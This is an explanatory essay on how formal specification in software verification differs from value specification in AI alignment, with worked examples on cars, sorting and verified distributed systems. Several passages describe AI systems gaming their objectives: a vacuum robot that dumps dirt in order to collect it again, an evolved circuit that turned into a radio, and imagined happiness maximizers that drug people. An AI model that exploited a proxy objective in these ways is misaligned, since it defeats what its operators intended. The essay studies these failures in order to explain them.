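# Formal specification and value specification: what divided AI verification from AI alignment

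## What are formal specification and value specification?

Formal verification checks a computer system by mathematical proof. An engineer writes a *formal specification*, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, and a program then tries to prove that a mathematical model of the system always satisfies it. *Formal methods* is the branch of computer science that specifies, designs and checks systems this way. Chip designers use its tools routinely, and since about 2016 some researchers have tried to extend them to systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars.

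AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers also need a statement of what the system should do, but theirs is broader. It must capture what people want from the system and remain correct even when the system pursues it hard. Producing such a statement is called *value specification*.

Formal specification and value specification are different tasks, though they can look the same when a requirement is simple enough. The difference soon appears as requirements become less simple. A car is one example.

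### The three inputs of a proof

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs:

- *S*, a model of the system;
- *E*, a model of the environment, meaning the assumptions about everything outside the system;
- Φ (the Greek letter phi), the property to verify, which is the formal specification.

The verifier returns yes if *S* satisfies Φ in *E*, and no otherwise. When the answer is no, it typically also returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the system in which Φ fails. Some tools also supply a proof when the answer is yes.

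A proof covers every run that *S* and *E* together allow, while a test covers only the runs that somebody thought to try. The proof needs *E* because almost no useful property would hold without some limit on what the world can do. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, the small program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware, where *E* might be a model of the operating system. For a controller, *E* would be a model of whatever it controls and reacts to.

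Engineers usually write *E* by hand, and a mistake in it can hide a bug. *Sciduction* (2012), an earlier paper with the same three inputs, makes that point and adds that knowing when to stop verifying often comes down to asking "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?" So formal methods researchers were familiar with the worry about right properties well before anyone applied it to AI.

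Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" loosely, to include simulations that search for violations of a formal specification without proving that there are none. The example below uses the strict sense, which requires such a proof.

### A car that keeps its distance

Suppose a car must always keep at least *d* meters from any object. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write this requirement as

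$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \mathrm{dist}(\mathit{vehicle}, \mathit{obstacle}) \ge d$$

The box means "at every moment in this interval", and the interval here starts now and never ends. Logics with operators like this are called *temporal logics*. If there are several obstacles, the inequality has to hold for each of them. Seshia and colleagues use nearly the same example, but apply the rule only while the car is moving. Otherwise a parked car would break it whenever a pedestrian brushed past.

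That formula is Φ. Suppose *d* is 2 meters and the other two inputs, *S* and *E*, are as simple as possible. In *S*, the car travels along a straight road at 10 meters per second (36 km/h). When its sensor detects an object 13 meters ahead or closer, the car brakes at 5 meters per second squared until it stops, which takes 2 seconds and 10 meters. In *E*, the only objects are stationary ones that were in the lane long before the car came near. Every run ends with the car stopped 3 meters from the object, so the verifier returns yes.

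Now change *E* and leave the car alone. The new environment allows a van to pull out of a driveway and block the lane 11 meters ahead, without warning. The car brakes at once, and this is the run:

| Seconds after the van appears | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the van (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

After about 1.4 seconds the distance drops below 2 meters, so the verifier returns no, with this run as the counterexample. Nothing has crashed, and a passenger might think the car did well, but the run still violates Φ. The earlier yes was also correct under the assumption that there were no vans in driveways. A proof of this kind always depends on such assumptions.

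### A car that drives considerately

If the requirement is instead that the car drive considerately, *S* can stay the same, but Φ has no formula yet. The verifier needs a formula that any given run either satisfies or violates, and the word "considerately" does not provide one.

Much of traffic law has the same character, because lawmakers wrote it for human readers. Sogokon and colleagues point to the "reasonable care" that drivers owe each other, whose meaning depends on social norms that may change. They also describe an effort to formalize German overtaking rules, one of which forbids endangering the road users behind. The researchers had to decide what "endangered" meant before their proof software could use the rule.

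Regulators of self-driving cars also face this problem. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) covers draft principles for deciding which vehicles may use public roads. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft takes careful and competent human drivers as its standard and lists behaviors under five themes, one of them "interaction with other road users". A verifier cannot take such a list as input, although a person can use it to judge a car.

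How much would somebody have to add? Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, tried to turn courtesy into mathematics, and their attempt is a good inventory of what the word leaves open. They started from inconvenience to another driver. (British law does something similar: it counts driving as inconsiderate only if it inconveniences other people.) They then gave the robot car a cost to minimize:

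$$C_R = C_R^{\,self} + \lambda_c \cdot \max\{0,\ C_H - C_H^{\,alt}\}$$

The first term covers the robot car's own objectives, such as safety, speed and comfort. $C_H$ is the human driver's cost, a number that rises when the human has to brake or slow down. $C_H^{\,alt}$ is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation, so the difference between them is the inconvenience that the robot car caused. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how heavily that inconvenience counts.

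The formula needs the other driver's cost function, which Sun and colleagues assumed the robot car had. It also needs a baseline for measuring inconvenience, and they tried three: the robot car is not on the road, it does everything it can to help the human, or it carries on as it was. The choice of baseline can reverse which maneuver counts as courteous. In one simulation, a human wants to turn right while the robot car approaches from the left. If the baseline is that the robot car carries on, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the courteous car can go first without causing extra inconvenience, and it does. Under either of the other baselines, it brakes and lets the human turn.

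Even then, a verifier has no precise claim to prove. Somebody would also have to specify how much inconvenience is too much, and *E* would have to model the people in the other cars, since whether a maneuver inconveniences them depends on where they are going and how they react.

### Constraints and objectives

Sun and colleagues wrote an *objective function*, the quantity that designers train or program a system to maximize. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is the *reward*. A cost is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

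The minimum-distance formula is a *constraint*. It separates runs that meet it from runs that violate it, but does not rank the runs within either group. Stopping 3 meters from an obstacle meets it just as well as stopping 30 meters away, and so does never leaving the garage. For this reason, engineers often pair a *safety* property (nothing bad ever happens) with a *liveness* property (something good eventually happens). Sogokon and colleagues give the standard combination, which is to reach the target within time *T* and stay in safe states throughout.

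An objective ranks runs instead, and a system that maximizes it keeps searching for runs that rank higher. A car told to "maximize your distance from other objects", rather than to "keep at least 2 meters away", would head for an empty field if it followed the instruction well enough.

Engineers can convert one form into the other to some extent. Many temporal-logic formulas have a score for how strongly a run satisfies or violates them. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) explains that, for a 2-meter rule like the one above, the score is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and depends only on the moment when the two vehicles are closest. Measured in meters, the run with the stationary object scores +1 and the run with the van scores −1. Engineers can also turn a quantity into a constraint by setting a threshold,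 such as a maximum deviation from the middle of the lane.

Current work uses both forms together. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, collected 19 rules for self-driving cars, of which 14 are logical formulas and 5 are quantities to minimize. They also tested how much the exact wording matters, using pairs of driving paths that people had already ranked. Their rule for staying on the correct side of the road originally applied to the car's whole outline. When they applied it only to the car's center point, the preferred path changed in 69 pairs. When they scored a car's clearance from other vehicles by the sum of its violations instead of the worst one, the preferred path changed in only 6. Some of these choices therefore matter much more than others, and it is not obvious beforehand which ones will.

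Value specification also requires that the statement stay right as the system gets better at pursuing it. Sun and colleagues had noticed this difficulty with self-driving cars. Older planning methods predicted where people would go and kept out of their way, which made the cars overly cautious. Newer methods took into account that people react to the car, and the cars began to cut people off and inch forward at intersections. The designers' objective had always left out other drivers' convenience, but this only became apparent when the cars got better at optimizing it.

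In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues define value specification as research that makes it easier to state our intended goals as objective functions. They discuss it alongside *error tolerance*, the design of systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Their example is a system that plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would be happy for it to rent computers to look through possible remedies, but not to cover the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. They want a cure "without doing anything drastic", but "drastic" is at least as hard to define as "considerately".

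### Two research programs

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, still covered both concerns. The paper set out the research behind an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. It listed verification ("Did I build the system right?") next to validity ("Did I build the right system?") and called for work on both. The people who took up that work mostly belonged to two groups, each with its own papers.

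The verification program grew out of formal methods and control engineering. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, then at the University of California, Berkeley, released the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in July 2016, as a white paper for a workshop on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University. They wanted AI-based systems to have strong, ideally provable, assurances of meeting mathematical requirements, and named formal specification as one of five challenges to achieving this. They had in mind physical machines with learned parts, such as a car with a neural network that recognizes pedestrians. The group's website, BerkeleyLearnVerify, lists driving, aircraft and robotics as its domains, and its case studies with industry include a neural network that steers an aircraft while it taxis.

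The alignment program began by studying machines that did not exist. On December 23, 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, released a research agenda (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014), later titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals, and they included a section on value specification. Two papers from 2016 brought the subject closer to existing technology. In another MIRI agenda, Taylor and colleagues looked for methods that would keep working as machine learning became far more capable. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents in machine learning systems,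 including those caused by a wrong objective function. They thought these accidents could be discussed productively without bringing in superintelligence.

Did these two groups really disagree about how hard it is to write down what people want from a machine? If so, is that why they stayed apart?

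## Does a proof of correctness depend on the specification being right?

It does, and Russell and colleagues explained why in a single paragraph in 2015. A verification theorem about an agent, meaning a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, has this form:

$$\text{environment satisfies } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behavior satisfies } \psi$$

Here φ (phi) stands for the assumptions about the environment, which the car example called *E*, and ψ (psi) is the formal specification. People who use the agent hope it will do them good, but the formula does not include this outcome. A verified agent can fail to do them good in two ways.

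The first is that φ is false, as it was when the van pulled out of the driveway. A theorem that assumes φ then gives no information about what the agent will do.

In the other case, the agent satisfies ψ and people dislike the result anyway. The cause can still be a false assumption in φ. Suppose ψ requires a car to stop within two seconds of detecting an obstacle, which is harmless if nobody is following closely, and φ includes the assumption that nobody is. If a truck is following closely, the car stops in two seconds, as required, and the truck runs into it.

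But ψ itself can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again.

A little bookkeeping shows where the requirement went wrong:

$$\text{dirt on floor at end} = \text{dirt at start} - \text{dirt collected} + \text{dirt dumped}$$

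If a cleaning robot could not dump dirt, collecting the most dirt would mean leaving the cleanest floor. But in a room with 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once collects 100 grams, while one that repeatedly dumps the dirt and collects it again can collect 1,000 grams and leave the floor no cleaner. Verification would not have helped if the specification had been "collect at least 500 grams", because a verifier would have approved the second robot and rejected the first. Russell and colleagues proposed specifying the cleanliness of the floor instead.

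### Why nobody can verify the specification itself

It is tempting to ask for a second proof, one that shows the specification is right. That proof would have to establish

$$\text{behavior satisfies } \psi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behavior is desirable}$$

and the right-hand side is not a formula. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody has made "beneficial" and "desirable" formal separately from ψ, so there is nothing to prove ψ against.

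Somebody could try to supply the missing formula, δ (delta). A proof that ψ implies δ might be worth having, particularly if δ is shorter than ψ or closer to what people care about. For the vacuum cleaner, δ might be "less than one gram of dirt remains on the floor", and an attempt to prove that "collect at least 500 grams" implies δ would fail at once. But proving that δ is itself right would need yet another formula, so at some point a person has to compare a formula with something that is not a formula.

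*Insertion Sort*, a chapter in the textbook *Software Foundations*, teaches students to prove a sorting program correct. It explains that they cannot prove they have the right specification, because the real one is an informal requirement in their minds. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

### How to specify sorting

This trouble affects precise tasks as well as vague words such as "beneficial". Sorting a list of numbers is about as precise as a task can be, and beginners still get its specification wrong. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has described how this happens in *program synthesis*, where a person writes a specification and a computer searches for a program that meets it.

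A new student will often write that the output list *A* must satisfy

$$\forall i, j:\ i < j \Rightarrow A[i] < A[j]$$

In words, each number in the list is less than every number after it. The synthesizer then produces a program that returns an empty list for every input. An empty list satisfies the rule because it has no pair of numbers that could break it.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input is not enough. Another program Shah mentions returns 0, 1, 2 and so on until the output is as long as the input. Given [2, 2, 1], it returns [0, 1, 2], which has the right length and is in order but is unrelated to the numbers the user wanted sorted.

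The student therefore adds that the output must be a *permutation* of the input: the same numbers, each appearing as many times as before, in any order. Both of the useless programs now fail. Unfortunately, so does every other program. These are the only permutations of [2, 2, 1]:

| Possible output | Every earlier number less than every later one? | Every earlier number at most every later one? |
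|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 1] | No | No |
| [2, 1, 2] | No | No |
| [1, 2, 2] | No, because 2 is not less than 2 | Yes |

If the specification uses "less than", no output satisfies it for this input. Changing "less than" to "at most" fixes the specification and makes [1, 2, 2] the only acceptable answer.

The repaired version matches the definition in Software Foundations, where a function is a sorting algorithm if its output is always sorted and a permutation of its input. The chapter's worked example is a list of eleven numbers with two 1s, two 3s and three 5s, so the student's "less than" would have failed there too. It would have worked on lists without repeats. Someone who tried only such lists could have trusted the specification for a long time, even though φ contained the unwritten assumption that the input has no repeats.

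Even the repaired version covers only what the program returns. The chapter proves nothing about speed, and the program takes roughly four times as long whenever the list doubles in length. This hardly matters for a short list, but a user with a very long one might reasonably complain that the program does not work, even though it has a complete proof of correctness.

### Bugs in verified systems

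Russell and colleagues called specification errors "ubiquitous" in software verification and reported a common observation that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. They gave no figures, but two years later *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provided some.

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. The computers follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for staying in agreement when machines crash or messages go missing, and protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three were research prototypes, of 20,000 to 54,000 lines each. The team read the code and the specifications, ran the systems while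 deliberately duplicating packets and causing disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number of bugs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Servers crash, hang, lose data or return wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program passes verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A faulty program passes, or the prover does not run |
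| Protocol | 0 | |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs depended on assumptions about it, so most of these 11 bugs were failures of φ. One of them was in Chapar, which was supposed to guarantee that no client sees an effect without its cause. In the team's test, client A stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read the request and stored a reply. The network then delivered A's first message again, and Chapar reapplied it, which restored "NA". Client C could now see the reply but not the request. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can duplicate or lose packets.

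A bug in Verdi shows how easily an assumption can go unnoticed. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed while listing the requests the first had missed. It crashed because code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified program ran out of memory, and the verification did not cover memory use.

The more interesting of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification did not require the server to discard duplicate requests. When a client gets no answer from a server, it sends its request again, because the original may have been lost. If the request was "add 1 to the counter" and the server carries it out twice, the total is wrong. IronFleet's server did discard duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to stop it from doing so, and the altered server still passed verification.

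IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They replied that they had known about the gap, and that *linearizability* as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove, did not include handling duplicates. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug, because applications generally expect each request to take effect exactly once. Both sides agreed on what the specification required, but they disagreed on whether it should have covered duplicates, and a proof cannot settle that question.

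The other specification bug was a simple slip. One of Chapar's example programs uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The programmer wrote a check for this, but it tested whether the *post* was empty and ran only when the post read "Uploaded", so it could never fail.

Russell and colleagues' account of two ways to fail assumes that somebody has really proved the theorem, and the tool bugs show that this assumption can be wrong. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message of the verifier's output, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

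The proofs still seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including mistakes in the protocols, and found no protocol mistakes. They also sampled 555 bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Twelve of these were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The team warned against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger, did more and had many more users, and three verified prototypes with 16 bugs between them are a small sample.

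Fonseca and colleagues also argued that an imperfect specification can be good enough, because a verified component breaks a verified property only if there is a mistake in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides it. IronFleet's specification had a gap, but its programmers had written the duplicate check correctly. Neither of the two specification bugs made the existing servers misbehave.

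### Hoare on requirements

Only 2 of the 16 bugs were in specifications, but these systems had unusually easy requirements. They implemented known protocols, and researchers had defined the properties to prove many years earlier. Specifications may still be the hard part for most software, which starts with a customer who has trouble explaining what they want.

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996), who invented a logic for proving programs correct, recalled that twenty years earlier it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. Programs had since grown to tens of millions of lines, and most of them worked, though formal proof had played only a small direct part. Hoare cited a count in which software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths that researchers had reliably attributed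 to dependence on computers. Most of those ten came from a couple of cases in which software miscalculated radiation doses for cancer patients.

According to Hoare, the great majority of projects that were cancelled or failed on delivery had begun to fail during the study of what the customer needed and where the product would be used. He said that customers did not know what they wanted, and kept changing their minds even after they said they did. Hoare called the step from requirements to specification "the most crucial stage in the whole project", and thought that finding a single error there would justify all the effort.

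He had been harder on his own field a year earlier, in *Unification of Theories* (1995). He recalled that researchers in formal methods had expected programmers to welcome their help gratefully, and that he had been the most mistaken of them. Software had often failed, but nearly always because of poor requirements analysis or poor management, which his field had not set out to solve.

Hoare was a very experienced observer, but this is his judgment, and he did not count the failed projects or sort them by cause. By "requirements" he also meant more than an incorrect ψ, since a customer's needs can change halfway through a project without the customer having made a logical mistake. Even so, Hoare was writing about ordinary commercial software nearly twenty years before Russell and colleagues, and he located the difficulty in the same place.

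Security is an important exception to his good news. In a later blog post with the same title, the computer scientist John Regehr noted that software makers were still shipping programs with security holes and patching them afterwards, while a market for exploits grew. He knew of no better solution than to verify security properties formally, though he expected some of them to be very difficult to formalize.

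### What a partial specification is good for

Every proof is relative to a specification, but this does not mean that a proof is worth little until someone has written down everything that matters. The sorting example helps to explain why.

The student's first specification accepted unwanted outputs, such as the empty list. This mistake is usually called *underconstraining*, and *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) deals with it. The second specification rejected a desirable output, [1, 2, 2], which is usually called *overconstraining*. If *D* means "the behavior is desirable", a specification that does not underconstrain satisfies ψ ⇒ *D*, so any behavior that meets it is desirable. A specification that does not overconstrain satisfies *D* ⇒ ψ, so any desirable behavior meets it.

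A partial specification rules out some things that people certainly do not want, without trying to describe everything they do want. Russell and colleagues cited seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers had mathematically checked it against a formal specification. This gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations, which is useful even without a theory of what makes an operating system beneficial. In the same way, a proof that a robot vacuum cleaner never drives down the stairs is useful even if the robot keeps dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

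Designers can also narrow φ. Russell and colleagues suggested that when designers know little about the environment, it may be practical to prove only that a system acts correctly *given the knowledge it has*. For a car, they might prove that it brakes whenever its sensor reports an obstacle. This proof needs no model of vans and driveways, but it doesn't guarantee that the sensor will detect a van.

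The risk of using a partial specification depends on where the program comes from. A human programmer asked to sort a list will not return an empty one, so leaving out the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input may never cause trouble. IronFleet's missing requirement was harmless for the same reason. A synthesizer, however, will accept any program that meets the specification, including one that always returns an empty list. Omissions are more likely to matter when a machine does more of the searching, and alignment researchers built much of their case on systems that search extensively for solutions.

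### How to check a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification is right, but there are several ways to find out that it is wrong.

Some checks need only the specification. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* lists three that researchers already used: satisfiability, non-validity and realizability. A specification is satisfiable if some behavior meets it, non-valid if some behavior breaks it, and realizable if some system can meet it whatever inputs it receives. The student's second specification passes the first two checks because the input [3, 1] has an acceptable output, [1, 3], and an unacceptable one, [3, 1]. But it is not realizable, because no program can meet it on the input [2, 2, 1]. A realizability check would have caught the mistake before anyone wrote code.

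*Vacuity* checks look for proofs that succeed trivially. For example, the rule "if the alarm sounds, the car stops" holds for every car without an alarm. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the manual for a commercial verification tool, describes how the tool detects such proofs by adding the statement "assert false" to the end of each rule. Any run that reaches this statement violates it and produces a counterexample. If the verifier still reports success, no run reaches the end of the rule, and the original success meant nothing. In the manual's example, a rule assumes something about the balance of account 0, but the program under test aborts whenever that account is queried, so there is no starting state left to check. The manual treats assertions that are always true as a special case, and Chapar's photo check was a similar mistake.

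A vacuity check would catch the program that returns an empty list, because the comparison between two numbers never happens, but it would miss the program that returns [0, 1, 2], because the comparison happens and succeeds. Certora warns that its check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, and refers users to *mutation testing*.

In mutation testing, an engineer damages the program on purpose and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that did this to IronFleet, randomly altering conditions, blocking updates and deleting statements. It rediscovered the missing requirement about duplicates after an average of 18 attempts when pointed at one function and 8,015 when pointed at another. Many damaged programs pass for uninteresting reasons, such as the deletion of a line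 that only prints a message, so a person still has to look at each one and decide whether the damage matters.

Counterexamples from ordinary verification can expose the opposite mistake, a specification that is too strict. When a verifier returns a run that breaks the rule, the engineer may decide that nothing is wrong with the run, as with the parked car and the pedestrian. The sensible response is then to change the rule. But a verifier returns only behavior that the specification forbids. The robot that dumps its dirt passes, so the verifier will never flag it. Mutation testing and program synthesis are better at revealing that a specification is too loose.

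Engineers can also prove things about the specification. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that, after a single "add 1" operation, the counter could show any value. Few people would accept a counter like that, and the gap in the specification is much easier to see from the theorem than from the specification itself.

Software Foundations suggests writing the specification in two different ways and proving that they are equivalent. Its example defines "sorted" once by comparing neighboring numbers and once by comparing every pair. This is a good way to catch slips, but it does not catch something the author forgot both times. A student who forgot to require that the output be a permutation of the input could complete the equivalence proof without noticing, even though both definitions would accept an empty list as the output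 for any input.

That is one reason to have other people check a specification. Hoare wanted the best and most experienced software architects to review every part of it and share responsibility for the outcome. Fonseca and colleagues recommended that tests of a specification come from developers who did not write it. Outsiders can miss things too. Fonseca's team admitted that it was not obvious to them at first that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicates.

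All these methods help a person see what a specification permits or forbids. They work well for sorting and for clean floors because people recognize a bad result immediately and mostly agree about it. Russell and colleagues doubted that people could write out their preferences explicitly for systems that act powerfully across many domains. Their example was turning an entire body of law into a single function for a machine to maximize. Even a literal translation was far beyond what researchers could do in 2015, and Russell and colleagues expected it to work badly anyway, because lawmakers assume that the people applying the law will do so flexibly, case by case, and already share the values behind it.

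## Why did alignment researchers hold that stating the objective was the hard problem?

Alignment researchers expected future AI systems to find plans that their programmers had never imagined. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) thought this would make a superintelligent machine both useful and dangerous, since programmers cannot rule out a plan they have not thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that he concentrated on such machines because more powerful minds have bigger effects on the world, so more is at stake. He added that he was not predicting such machines soon.

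Alignment researchers argued that what people want has many parts, that people cannot list them all, and that a system that optimizes hard will exploit whatever the list leaves out. Later evidence has weakened some of these claims more than others.

### Wants with many parts

Yudkowsky calls the first claim the *complexity of value*. The page *Complexity of value* on the forum LessWrong explains it by contrasting values with facts. A system that learns to answer many different problems correctly picks up general methods of reasoning that carry over to new problems. Hunter-gatherers never faced anything like general relativity, yet people with the same kind of brain worked it out. Values have no such simple core, according to the thesis, so a system that has learned to do good things in three situations may still do something bad in a fourth.

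The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, happiness and truth. A desire to survive explains much of what people do, but nobody can derive the whole list from it.

"Complex" here means that a full description would be long. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines someone who wishes for their mother, trapped in a burning building, to be farther from its center. Throwing her out of the building would grant the wish. If the wish also requires her to survive, she may still come out badly burned. Yudkowsky thought the full description was much longer than people expect when they make a wish, but still finite, since a finite brain produces all these judgments.

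### Why the list stays incomplete

Designers can usually write an objective to account for a problem they know about, but they may not foresee every problem. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but may not think of all the other damage the robot could do, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls.

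Soares also argued that adding penalties one at a time fails because each penalty rules out one method but leaves the system maximizing the same objective. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple system to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then having a more powerful system produce as much of it as possible. Soares expected the powerful system to build huge numbers of cheap mechanical dolls that set off the recognizer. If the designers required real humans, it could drug people. If they forbade drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains.

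Besides these imaginary systems, Soares described a real one. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that they had set an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, the algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation containing only the features people considered relevant, it would have had to build a real oscillator.

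Lawyers and economists have long dealt with incomplete instructions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared a robot's reward function to an employment contract and urged AI researchers to treat a misspecified reward as a fundamental difficulty, not just bad engineering. No contract covers everything, but people can work under incomplete contracts because they also rely on shared norms. A mover does not need a clause about vases, because he already knows that his customers would consider it wrong to smash one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to take such norms into account too. On this view, an incomplete objective is normal, and it causes trouble when a machine has no other source of guidance.

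### The cost of leaving something out

A small example shows why the strength of the optimization matters. Suppose an office robot has 10 hours a week to divide between cleaning (*x* hours) and watering the plants (*y* hours), and the true value of its work is

$$\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 10$$

Because of the square roots, the first hour spent on either job does the most good. The designer forgot about the plants, so the written objective is just *x*.

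| Hours cleaning (*x*) | Hours watering (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

As the robot goes from one hour of cleaning to five, the written objective and the true value both rise, so anyone who tested the objective over this range would think it was fine. The sixth hour lowers the true value by only 0.02, while the tenth lowers it by 0.84, almost two thirds of the total loss.

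Soares cited a stronger claim, the *fragility of value*, which holds that getting even one part wrong, such as giving too little weight to freedom, could destroy nearly all the value. Yudkowsky's illustrations mostly remove a part entirely, as in a future without boredom, where people might replay one excellent experience forever. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong, and the office robot example partly supports her objection. Suppose the designer remembers the plants but gives them half the weight they deserve, so that the objective is √*x* + ½√*y*. The robot then cleans for 8 hours and waters for 2, which loses 5 percent of the possible value, while forgetting the plants loses 29 percent. Underweighting something can be much less harmful than omitting it, at least when the first few hours spent on it matter most.

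### When an omission becomes ruinous

Soares quoted Stuart Russell's 2014 remark that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values, which is very bad if people care about one of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which the damage has no limit.

In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people care about, each with a minimum value. A person's utility *U* increases with every attribute, but resources are limited, so only states *s* with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. The constraint function *C* also increases with every attribute. The robot receives a *proxy*, an objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It keeps increasing the proxy's value toward the maximum possible.

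Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled. That is why the office robot ends with no hours for the plants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this result is unsurprising and might not even be bad.

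The second theorem concerns how bad it can get. The condition is that for every utility level *u*, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, which in this setting means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any *u*, however low, and any proxy that leaves something out, optimization pushes utility down to *u* or below, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds: if the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy escapes this guarantee.

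The office robot cannot do unlimited damage, because it cannot spend fewer than zero hours on the plants. For a case with a lower floor, keep *x* + *y* = 10 but let *y* go negative, and let the true value be −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. This satisfies the condition. Each unit of *y* below zero roughly doubles the harm:

| Floor for *y* | Where the robot ends | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | −1 |
| −5 | (15, −5) | −32 |
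| −10 | (20, −10) | −1,024 |

By contrast, if the true value were just *x* + *y*, like the total in two bank accounts, the robot could move everything into *x* without reducing that value. The set in the theorem would be unbounded, so the condition would fail. An incomplete objective therefore leads to unlimited harm only if the missing attribute can fall a long way and gains elsewhere eventually stop making up for it.

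Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content online. They suppose its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so a proxy would probably leave well-being out. In their simulation, total utility rose at first and then fell below where it had started, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

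They also found two ways to avoid the problem. One is to make the robot hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot must then avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Amodei and colleagues had considered penalizing changes to the environment and found that much depends on what the result is compared with. A robot that must keep the room as it was will also resist changes made by other people. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" can be drastic when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The courteous car had a similar difficulty with its baseline.

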